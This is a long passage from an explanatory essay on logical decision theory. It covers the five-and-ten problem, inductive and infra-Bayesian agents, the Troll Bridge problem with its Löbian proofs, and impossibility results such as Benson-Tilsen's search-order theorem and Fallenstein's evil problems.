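- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. To get that evidence, the agent follows the hypothesis in some rounds as a test and adds up the rewards minus the promises. Over the rounds in which the agent turns the hypothesis down, this total must fall without limit.

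With the two bills, let $10 be a reward of 1 and $5 a reward of 0.5. Suppose the agent always takes the five and correctly estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" predicts more than 0.5 in every round, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly 1, so the total stays at 0, and the agent never gets the evidence to reject the hypothesis. It must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must approach 1, and it must take the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

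The spurious claim that taking the ten pays nothing does not influence the agent here. A hypothesis that promises a reward of 0 never promises more than the agent's own estimate, so the agent can ignore it. Modal UDT avoided this problem for a similar reason.

The same reasoning gives a general theorem. If each problem in the sequence has an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and the agent can quickly identify that option and its minimum, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of those minimums. Oesterheld and colleagues infer that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

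The theory also handles a choice that no logically omniscient agent could make consistently. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew it would choose the first option would prefer the second, and vice versa. The boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first, since the second pays nothing whenever it is chosen. The agent loses 0.5 every round compared with what the second option "would have" paid, but no agent could collect that money.

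Learning theorists usually ask an agent to keep its regret low, where regret is how much less reward it gets than it would have got from some other course of action. A deterministic agent can't do this in the example above, but one with an independent source of randomness can. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can require an agent to minimise the rewards it actually gets.

They construct an agent of this kind by holding an auction in each round, in which hypotheses bid for control of the choice and none can bid more than it has. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays what it promised, and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that adds up to infinity over time, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test. The total handed out per round shrinks towards zero.

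This can be extremely slow. In one scheme they suggest, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the five and promises 0.5, and the first to recommend the ten is number five. It must save more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about 150,000 rounds. If it were number ten, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim to say how an agent should spend ten hours of computing on one problem, and they think no theory could. So their theory doesn't settle which bill an agent should take if it faces the choice only once.

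It also doesn't protect the agent from disasters. The agent aims only for the highest reward in the current round, whatever that does to later ones. It might follow a hypothesis that predicted a high reward for pressing a button, even if pressing it made every later reward zero. The theorem about guaranteed minimums would still hold, because the later minimums would be zero too.

### Judging actions by the worst case

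Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Ordinary Bayesian learners need it for their strongest guarantees. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption implausible for an agent in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

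An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions. The agent values each action at its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, and takes the action with the highest value.

Which bill the agent takes depends on its hypotheses. If its only hypothesis is that the ten could pay anything from $0 to $10, the worst case is $0, so it takes the five. If it instead gives 60% probability to the hypothesis that the ten pays $10 and 40% to the hypothesis that allows anything from $0 to $10, the ten is worth 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $0 = $6, so it takes the ten.

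Unlike the other two theories, infra-Bayesianism gives a guarantee for a single choice. If the agent's set of distributions includes the true one, its expected payoff is at least the value it calculated. But an agent that takes the five and gets $5 satisfies that guarantee. To do better, it has to find out what the ten pays. Demski describes infra-Bayesian learning as relying on voluntary experiments, like those of his own agent, so an agent that is pessimistic enough about the ten may never try it.

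Demski also says that a logical inductor eventually learns every partial model of the world that applies, while an infra-Bayesian learner ends up giving probability 1 only to the most useful one.

Some infra-Bayesian models resemble the promises of Oesterheld and colleagues' hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a paper on learners that use set-valued models, describes a class in which each model has one recommended action for each situation. The model sets a minimum for the expected sum of that action's reward and a score for the next situation, and it allows any outcome for every other action. Such a model can be useful without any estimate of what the other actions would lead to.

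Aryal and colleagues have implemented the theory in a working program, which they describe as the first of its kind. The program stores a hypothesis as a finite set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is a constant. Each pair assigns a payoff function f the value λE[f] + b, where E[f] is the expected payoff under μ, and the program uses the lowest of these values. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the program adds their expected payoff to b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later evaluations consistent with its earlier ones.

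The program had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment with the kind of uncertainty that such sets represent, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one round to the next, so it can't encounter an irreversible disaster. It also starts with a world model that specifies what type of environment it is in, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem has to work out the consequences of its actions from its own code and the code of the world.

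## Why do these repairs fail on the Troll Bridge problem?

The chicken rule and exploration both sometimes make an agent take an action for reasons other than its expected results. The Troll Bridge problem penalizes agents for doing this. Sam Eisenstat discovered the problem and proved the main results about it, which Demski wrote up in *Troll Bridge*.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0. The agents of the last two sections stay put because they can prove that the bridge would blow up if they crossed, even though any agent with sound logic could apparently cross and collect the 10.

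### The version in pure logic

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Demski's agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. This is essentially modal UDT, which handles the two bills correctly. A shorter agent is enough to show the problem:

```
U():  if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
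      if A() = cross, return 10
      otherwise return 0

A():  if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", return cross
      otherwise return stay
```

Let B be the sentence "if A crosses, U returns −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that A crosses.
3. A's code makes it cross only if PA proves "if A crosses, U returns 10".
4. U can't return both −10 and 10, so PA proves that A doesn't cross.
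5. PA can also check the proof mentioned in line 3 and read A's code, so it proves that A does cross.
6. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U returns −10.
7. So, still supposing that PA proves B, if A crosses, U returns −10. This is B itself.
8. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

Demski goes directly from the conflicting payoffs to the inconsistency, and a reader worked out lines 4 and 5 in the comments.

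If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, because A would then cross and, by lines 4 to 6, PA would be inconsistent. So A stays and gets 0.

This failure differs from the one with the two bills, where "if A returns 10, U returns 0" was true only because A didn't return 10. Here PA can't prove that A stays, because such a proof would also establish "if A crosses, U returns 10", since anything follows from a false premise, and A would then cross. The chicken rule is therefore implicit in A and works as intended. But A crosses only in the odd models of PA, where "PA proves a contradiction" is true, and the bridge blows up in all of those models. Those models gave the right value for the five-dollar bill because its payoff didn't depend on what PA can prove, whereas the payoff for crossing does depend on it.

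Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it should arguably be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, because it acts only on proofs. It can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

He compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An agent that follows evidential decision theory refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The proof-based agent similarly refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent. Both agents evaluate an action by adding "I do this" to what they know and working out what follows, as if they had observed the action.

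One commenter pointed out that the argument depends on what A does when it finds no proof. If A crossed by default, crossing would no longer show that PA had proved anything. Demski answered that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on its default action, and that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default.

### Why the size of the loss makes no difference

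An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it is fairly confident in its own logic, it can treat the explosion as a small risk and cross. Demski's second version shows that such an agent can still refuse:

```
A():  if P(cross) = 0, cross
      if P(stay) = 0, stay
      otherwise take the action with the higher expected utility
      (if they are equal, stay)
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule for probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line is what makes the agent cross. The agent's probabilities "respect logic", meaning the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute.

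Let B again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that B is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, either P(cross) was 0 or crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. Crossing can't have had the higher expected utility. The agent gives B probability 1, so it values crossing at −10, and it values staying at 0.
4. So P(cross) was 0, the first line made the agent cross, and the troll blew up the bridge.
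5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent therefore gives B probability 1, values crossing at −10 and stays.

Step 3 requires only that the explosion be worse than staying. If the explosion had a payoff of −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent would value crossing at −0.000001 and still refuse, giving up a possible gain of 10. An agent that weighed the two outcomes by their probabilities would cross unless it thought the chance of a safe crossing was below about one in ten million. This agent never weighs them, because it has proved that crossing leads to the explosion.

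So the defence of the proof-based agent, that it can't take calculated risks, doesn't apply here. Demski considers this refusal an outright mistake.

Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help. For an agent that crosses when the two actions look equally good, the proof works again if the troll also blows up the bridge after a tie. The argument also doesn't need an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, only one that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. One commenter thought that an agent 99% sure of a safe crossing would cross. Demski replied that proofs also hold for an uncertain agent, so if the Löbian argument works, the 99% becomes 0.

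### From the chicken rule to exploration

It seems that an agent could learn that the bridge is safe by occasionally crossing at random. Demski argues that random exploration is too similar to the chicken rule for this to work. He describes a series of rules, each a small change from the one before:

- Take an action if you prove that you won't take it.
- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
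- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small threshold.
- Take an action at random with some small probability.

The rule about proofs and the rule about probability 0 are equivalent for an agent whose probabilities respect logic, provided it gives positive probability to everything it can't refute. The threshold extends the rule to unlikely actions, because an agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes, and its estimates for them may be nearly as bad as undefined ones. Random exploration has almost the same effect as the threshold, but the randomness comes from outside the agent, not from its own probabilities.

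Each of these rules can make the agent take an action it doesn't think is a good idea, which the troll considers a dumb reason to cross. So if the agent explores, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore, or when PA is inconsistent.

Demski's exploring agent plays repeatedly. In most rounds it follows the code above, except that it breaks ties at random. In a few rounds it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10 in a particular round, and it crosses in that round. Its reason can't have been that crossing looked better, so either it was exploring or P(cross) was 0. The bridge blows up in both cases. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

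This agent crosses only when exploring, so the bridge blows up every time. The agent's experience confirms the proof, much as damaged agents confirmed that the right-hand path was bad in the cosmic ray example.

Demski calls the result a "catch-22" because an agent with a chicken rule is vulnerable to the Troll Bridge proof, while an agent without one is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He considers either finding an entirely different way to exclude spurious proofs or accepting that agents will sometimes fall for this kind of reasoning.

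### Would a logical inductor stop crossing?

Demski considers an agent that explores and otherwise chooses by the prices of a logical inductor, the market in logical claims from the last section. He claims that it may cross the bridge for a long time, reliably getting 10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then stop crossing when it finds the Löbian proof.

Demski omits the proof because it is more complicated than the others. An earlier post, *passing troll bridge*, discusses the mechanics. In a market where the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as somebody proves it, the agent "probably converges to failure". A standard logical inductor, whose prices needn't jump, appears able to fail too. Neither post contains a full proof, so the claim is plausible but not established.

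The standard inductor fails because of how it limits traders' losses. Once a sentence has a proof, traders can't lose money by buying shares in it, so the limit no longer restricts those purchases. If a proof appeared that crossing blows up the bridge, some trader could buy enough shares in that claim to outbid everyone who thought the bridge was safe. The agent would then believe the claim and, in ordinary rounds, not cross. The Löbian argument needs this link between a proof of the explosion and the agent not crossing.

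The same loophole weakens an argument from the last section, in which a rich trader kept the agent taking the five indefinitely by betting that the ten paid nothing. If a proof appears that taking the ten pays $10, another trader can buy unlimited shares in that claim and overwhelm the rich trader. The post's author still suspects that a suitable ordering of proofs could lead any given logical inductor to settle on either bill.

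The author limits how many shares a trader can buy according to its wealth, even when the sentence has a proof. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5. One rich trader, the "enforcer", starts buying shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and commits its whole budget if the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks slightly better than staying, so the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the enforcer usually lose, because the bridge blows up only when the agent is exploring. Even if a proof of the explosion appeared, the agent might not believe it, so the Löbian argument fails.

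The author admits that this is "horribly hacky". It assumes that news of past crossings doesn't arrive in an order biased towards explosions. It also relies on the unproved claim that a gambler who keeps making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost never catch up. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some fast traders can exploit it, but the author says that all the good properties proved for the original still hold.

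Demski finds this kind of solution unprincipled. The agent crosses because it is slow to accept statements that have proofs. Accepting them faster would normally be an improvement, since traders can make free money from the delay, but here it would stop the agent from crossing. He would want a reason for allowing the delay in this case other than that the agent does better.

### Do genuine counterfactuals have shorter proofs?

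In the five-and-ten problem, the genuine proof about taking the ten is shorter than the spurious one, so proof length might be a way to tell them apart. Garrabrant informally conjectured that if PA has a much shorter proof of "if X, then Y" than of "if X, then not Y", then Y would happen if X were true.

Eisenstat refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, and Demski says that the Troll Bridge problem was originally a counterexample to such accounts. The payoffs are 10, 0 and 5:

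```
U():  if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
      if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
      otherwise return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
      otherwise return 2
```

PA proves "if A returns 1, U returns 0". The proof starts by supposing, inside PA, that A returns 1 but U doesn't return 0.

1. Since U doesn't return 0, PA is consistent.
2. Since A returns 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves "if A returns 1, U returns 10".
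3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that A returns 1. It therefore proves that U returns 10.
4. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

PA does not prove the opposite, "if A returns 1, U doesn't return 0", because in the nonstandard models where PA proves a contradiction, A's search succeeds, A returns 1 and U returns 0. Only "if A returns 1, U returns 0" has a proof, so the difference in proof length is as large as possible. The conjecture therefore implies that if A had returned 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. But PA is consistent, so one would expect A to have got 10 by returning 1, instead of the 5 it gets by returning 2.

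A still fails if it searches only proofs of up to n characters, even though PA can then prove both that A gets 0 if it returns 1 and that A gets 10 if it returns 1. The length of the first proof grows only with the logarithm of n, while the second must be longer than n characters, because A would otherwise find it and return 1.

Eisenstat answers the objection that intuition is unreliable in such a strange case by identifying the step where the proof fails as an account of what would happen. Line 2 is an inference from A's action back to the search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but to work out what would happen if A returned 1, one should hold fixed whatever comes before the action and follow only its effects. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an action and its causes. Eisenstat concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logic.

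### Is it a mistake to stay?

Several commenters on Demski's post thought the agent was reasoning sensibly. In one commenter's version, the agent argues that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. That would make it inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. Another commenter added that an agent will never act if it acts only when certain of its own consistency, but that it does nothing wrong by looking for a certainty that isn't available.

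Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that she therefore shouldn't make the sacrifice. She has judged the move by what it would show about her before working out what it would achieve.

The commenter objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day should treat a dumb-looking move as evidence that she will play badly later. Demski conceded this, but still thought it circular to call a move dumb only because bad moves are expected to follow it, while expecting those bad moves only because the move is dumb. He also allowed that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player than the circular one. This defense doesn't apply to the agent that uses probabilities, because it could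 cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is dumb.

I think Demski is right to separate the two agents. An observer who knows either agent's code and sees it start to cross in the ordinary way should expect an explosion. But the agent is choosing whether to cross, and the one that uses probabilities relies on the observer's inference instead of estimating the risk.

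### Is the troll unfair?

The version in pure logic meets Benson-Tilsen's definition of a fair problem. Whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on which agent is at the bridge, so every agent that crosses gets the same payoff. A one-line program that always crosses gets 10.

The probabilistic version is harder to defend, because the troll examines why the agent crossed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when agents would choose to keep their own decision rules, treats it as unfair to punish agents for the details of how they think. The troll is unfair by this standard, but it never punishes the agent. If the agent's logic is sound and it gives probability 0 only to what it can refute, the first line of its code never takes effect. The agent misses out on the 10 because of what it believes about crossing.

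Defenders of proof-based agents have a different complaint. They told Demski that it makes perfect sense for such an agent to think its action can control whether PA is consistent. If so, the agent's reasoning isn't bad, and a troll that treats it as bad is unfair. Demski agrees that this is the crux for the proof-based agent. He thinks the troll should count a reason as dumb only if supporters of the theory being tested would also find it dumb.

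This excludes some trolls. One commenter proposed a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad, and tried to show that almost every decision theory would then fail. Demski answered that this assumes an agent should value actions according to such proofs, which is the question in dispute.

The same commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof, or erase the proof afterwards. But the proof is short, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss the proof might not have learned anything useful either. Demski also objected that deciding when to stop is a hard, unsolved problem, and that evidential decision theory doesn't include a method for doing it.

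### Agents that don't use proofs

A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, typically doesn't reason about proofs, but a troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the learner explores. If the learner starts with a low estimate of the reward for crossing, it crosses only when exploring, gets blown up each time and never learns to cross. If its starting estimate is high enough, it crosses from the beginning without needing to explore. The troll then leaves it alone, and its rewards confirm the estimate.

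Demski says this isn't really the same problem, because the outcome depends on the learner's starting beliefs. The troll could also punish any crossing not backed by a record of safe crossings. Then no learner could build up that record, so none could cross safely. But the learner would be reasoning correctly, like someone who avoids a fire that burns them every time. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he turns this into two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem: the agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could simply have crossed.

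The reinforcement learner can learn to cross the bridge without a theory of counterfactuals if it starts out optimistic enough. Demski found it plausible that good learning algorithms would eventually discard any hypotheses that fail at the bridge. But a highly capable learner would presumably develop logical reasoning internally, and he would still want to know how that reasoning avoided the proof.

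### Counterfactuals that agree with conditionals only in fact

Demski's Dutch book argument supports conditional expectations, but an agent that uses them to choose actions does not cross the bridge. His 2021 proposal therefore lets counterfactual and conditional expectations differ in hypothetical cases.

In his simplest example, an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it takes the action with the higher one. The Löbian argument starts by supposing there is a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so it still crosses. It crosses because crossing looks good, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10. The supposed proof therefore doesn't make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

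If the proof doesn't exist, nothing forces the conditional expectation down to −10 in reality. It can also be 10, and then the bookie has no difference to exploit. The two expectations differ only in a situation that never occurs.

The drawback is that proofs constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its counterfactuals. A proof of "if I cross, I get −10" no longer determines what the agent thinks would happen if it crossed.

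A troll could try to exploit this by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations differ. Demski answers that such a troll would punish anyone who didn't follow evidential decision theory. An agent that does follow it stays, so nobody could cross safely, and staying would be the right choice.

One commenter had a stronger objection. An agent can't just be told that crossing is worth 10, because some system has to produce the agent's counterfactual expectations, and a troll could blow up the bridge if that system is inconsistent. If the system is enough like PA, the original proof works inside it. Demski replied that his system would have much weaker rules than PA, so the proof needn't work there, but he conceded that the wrong starting beliefs could bring the problem back. His theory would permit a rational agent to cross, without showing that staying is irrational.

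Demski also needed a way for the agent to learn its counterfactual expectations. He thought bets that are called off when their condition is false could help, but the usual way of constructing them fails here. Normally, a bet that the bridge will blow up if the agent crosses combines a bet on "the agent crosses and the bridge blows up" with a hedge that pays if the agent stays. A proof that crossing causes an explosion makes a bet on "the agent crosses and the bridge survives" worthless, which pushes the conditional price of an explosion to 100%. Demski suggested selling the bet and the hedge only as a single contract, so that a trader who relied on the proof could profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. Demski acknowledged that this sounded like "a huge hack".

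It isn't clear that anyone has constructed the theory since 2021. Readers later asked under Demski's post whether anyone had attempted the mathematics. One commenter claimed to have a fairly simple theory that crosses the bridge and keeps the two kinds of expectation in agreement, but hadn't fully formalised it and couldn't explain how an agent would learn. Demski and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. Their agents still value an action by conditional expectation, and the researchers only conjecture which extra conditions would let an agent with limited computing power reason sensibly about the consequences of its own choices.

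## What has been proved impossible?

Several repairs fail on the Troll Bridge problem, but this doesn't show that every possible agent would fail. A few theorems cover whole classes of agents. Most are about agents that choose by searching for proofs, because logicians can calculate exactly what these agents do.

### The payoff an agent tries first

Benson-Tilsen worked out the choices of one such class. Like the 2011 agent, the agent has an oracle for what PA can prove, but it has no chicken rule. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The problem is fair, and PA can prove the true payoff of every action.

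The agent's choice depends on only two numbers for each action, the true payoff and the payoff it tries first, because those are the only payoffs it can record. Suppose it recorded 7 for the ten-dollar bill without having tried 7 first. PA would prove that taking the ten pays 7 and also that it pays 10, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. PA would then prove "if I take the ten, I get u" for every u, including the payoff the agent tried first, so the agent would have stopped at that payoff and never recorded 7.

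Suppose the agent first tries 5 for the five and 0 for the ten.

1. It records 5 for the five, since the first payoff it tries is the true one.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. PA then also proves that taking the ten pays 0, so the agent records 0 for the ten.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
4. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, it doesn't. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.
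5. The agent therefore records 0 for the ten, takes the five and gets 5.

Now suppose the agent first tries 10 for both bills. It records 10 for the ten and 5 for the five, unless PA proves that it doesn't take the five. In that case it records 10 for both, and the bills tie. If the agent broke ties in favour of the five, it would then take the five after PA had proved that it wouldn't, which can't happen if PA is sound. So a tie is possible only if the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, and it takes the ten in every case.

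Ties aside, the agent takes the five exactly when the payoff it first tries for the ten is below both 5 and the payoff it first tries for the five. An agent that first tries 0 for both takes whichever bill its tie-breaking rule favours. With more than two actions, the agent can compare them in pairs. Benson-Tilsen shows that one action always wins all its comparisons, but it may be the worst action. For example, an agent that first tries 0 for a $1 bill, −1 for a $5 bill and −2 for a $10 bill takes the $1 bill.

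Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the only search strategy that guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs are, is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. Take the action for which the payoff tried first is lowest, and suppose that some possible payoff y is higher. Another action might pay y, and by the rule for pairs the agent would then prefer that other action, however much the first action paid. So even the lowest payoff tried first must be the highest possible payoff.

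This strategy is the chicken rule in another form, just as modal UDT's search from the best outcome down is.

The proof assumes that the neglected action could pay more than y, so there is a small exception when payoffs have a maximum. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to the ten, an agent that starts by valuing the ten at 5 and the five at 10 is guaranteed to get the best available payoff, even if someone changes the bills' values. An agent that starts by valuing either bill at 0 has no such guarantee.

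The theorem covers agents that reason only by deduction and know everything PA can prove. Benson-Tilsen calls it "some small evidence" that such agents can't avoid crippling their self-knowledge. The theorem doesn't cover agents that are uncertain about the consequences of their own beliefs.

### Fair problems that a given theory fails

Even a good search order doesn't guarantee the best result in every fair problem, because PA can't always prove how much utility each action yields. A LessWrong member, drnickbone, argued that for every decision theory there is a fair problem in which it does badly and a simple rival does well. Fallenstein proved a version of this in provability logic and called such problems "evil".

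In an evil problem for a theory T, an agent gets the second-best outcome if it makes the same choice T makes in that problem, and the best outcome if it chooses differently. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best. The problem is fair because T's choice is a fixed fact, so all agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Provability logic guarantees that T and the problem both have definite results, even though each depends on the other, if T refers to the problem only inside □, as modal UDT does.

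*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version that doesn't depend on proofs. An agent can take one of two boxes. It knows that the transparent box holds $1,000, and that the opaque box holds $2,000 if decision theory X doesn't permit taking it and nothing if X does.

- If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
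- If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits both, the opaque box is empty. A rival theory that requires the transparent box never does worse and may do better.

The argument assumes that X always permits at least one action, but not every theory does. Ratificationism, for example, permits only actions that still look best once the agent has decided on them, and sometimes there are none. If what X permits depends on the agent's prior beliefs, whoever fills the box can take those into account too.

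Causal decision theorists usually reply to Newcomb's problem that people who take one box get rich only because the predictor offered them better options. Skalse points out that this reply fails here because everyone faces the same two boxes with the same contents. The person filling the opaque box also only has to work out what X recommends, not predict the agent, and it must be possible to work out what X recommends if anyone is to use it.

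One might still deny that the agents face the same problem. An agent that knows which theory it follows has different beliefs about its own choice from an agent that follows a rival theory, even if their boxes are identical. Skalse thinks this answer may be satisfactory, but it would also disqualify some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, because two agents that can predict their own choices there have different beliefs about what the predictor put in the box.

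Another answer is that X is right to recommend the transparent box. If X had recommended the opaque one, the box would have been empty and X's followers would have got nothing. Fallenstein similarly says that in an evil problem, if the agent had returned another action, that action would have been punished instead. Replacing the agent with a different program improves the result, but changing the agent's own output doesn't. Skalse objects to this answer because the rational choice then seems to depend on which theory one already follows, since the rival isn't wrong to take the opaque box.

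A commenter on Fallenstein's proof thought the rival wins only by thinking longer. The rival works out what T does and then does something else, and T could do just as well if given the rival's answer. This seems right about a rival that reasons its way to the best outcome. A program that always takes the same action doesn't reason, but it wins only if that action happens to be the right one. In either case, it is unreasonable to expect an account of untaken actions to succeed in *every* fair problem.

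### Enough axioms for any one problem

Fallenstein's optimality theorem shows how much of that demand modal UDT can meet. Suppose one can prove in provability logic that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Then there is a finite list of true axioms such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get if it searches for proofs in PA plus those axioms. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for proofs of limited length.

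The simplest axioms list the outcome of each action. For the two bills, the axioms are that a program that always takes the ten gets 10 and one that always takes the five gets 5. Because the problem is provably fair, the agent can infer "if I take the ten, I get 10". Because the axioms are true, the agent can't first find a proof that some action gets it more than 10, so it takes the ten.

An agent that needs someone to list the answers isn't much use, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that general axioms are enough. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For every problem of this kind, there is a number n for which modal UDT does as well as possible using PA+n. For example, modal UDT with PA+1 crosses the Troll Bridge if the troll checks only whether PA is consistent, but not if the troll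 checks whether PA+1 is consistent.

The theorem doesn't conflict with evil problems, because no single n works for all of them. An agent that uses PA+n fails its own evil problem. An agent with a larger n can solve that problem, but it has an evil problem of its own.

At a commenter's suggestion, Fallenstein also proved that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival modal theory on any one of these provably fair problems if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. This supports the commenter's view that the winner in an evil problem has worked out something the loser hasn't.

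### Ten dollars, unless PA proves you won't take it

The optimality theorem requires payoffs to depend only on what the agent does. Fallenstein found that modal UDT can settle for second best when they also depend on what PA can prove about the agent. The example has two actions and three outcomes:

```
U():  if A() = 5, return 5
      if A() = 10 and PA proves A() ≠ 10, return 0
      if A() = 10 and PA doesn't prove A() ≠ 10, return 10
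```

A program that always takes the ten gets 10, since a sound system can't prove that the program doesn't take the ten. Modal UDT with PA takes the five. Let B be the sentence "if A takes the ten, U returns 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that A takes the ten.
2. A searches from the best outcome down, and PA proves "if A takes the five, U returns 5". So A takes the ten only if it first finds a proof that the ten pays 10 or that it pays 5.
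3. Either proof conflicts with B, so PA proves that A doesn't take the ten.
4. U therefore returns 0.
5. So if PA proves B, B is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B.
6. If A really took the ten, then by line 3 PA would have proved something false. So A takes the five.

Changing the agent's output here wouldn't also change what it is punished for, so this isn't an evil problem. PA can't prove that A leaves the ten, for the same reason it couldn't prove that the agent stays off the Troll Bridge. So it seems that A would have got 10 by taking it. But, as at the bridge, A takes the ten only in nonstandard models of PA, where U returns 0.

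Fallenstein was most bothered that nothing warns the agent that its choice might be wrong. Suppose instead that one action pays if PA is consistent and the other pays if it isn't. An agent that uses PA can't prove what either action pays, so its choice is clearly a guess. But in Fallenstein's example, PA assigns exactly one outcome to each action, 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. Modal UDT counts as choosing optimally under this condition, yet a wrong answer seems to satisfy it.

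An agent that uses PA+1 takes the ten in this example. But one can write a similar problem for any stronger system by having U check what that system proves.

### When the problem predicts the agent

Patrick LaVictoire, who worked on the example with Herreshoff, found a pair of problems that no modal decision theory can solve both of. In each, the agent chooses left or right. The agent wins the first problem if PA proves that it goes left, and the second if PA proves that it goes right. PA acts much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Either problem is easy by itself, since a program that always goes left wins the first and one that always goes right wins the second.

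The proof relies on the fact that a modal agent's choice depends only on which statements are provable. If PA were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, so the agent would get the same answers in both problems and make the same choice. PA can prove this. Now suppose the agent wins both. PA then proves that the agent goes left in the first problem and right in the second. Since these choices differ, PA also proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if PA is consistent.

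A program that recognised the two problems by their text could win both. Modal agents can't do this because they learn about a problem only from what can be proved about it.

Another solution is to use a stronger predictor. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* pointed out that a modal agent can win both problems if the predictor uses PA+100. The agent only has to take one action when its proof search succeeds and another when it fails. The commenter suspected that a similar set of problems with N actions requires a predictor of strength at least PA+(N − 1), but gave no full proof.

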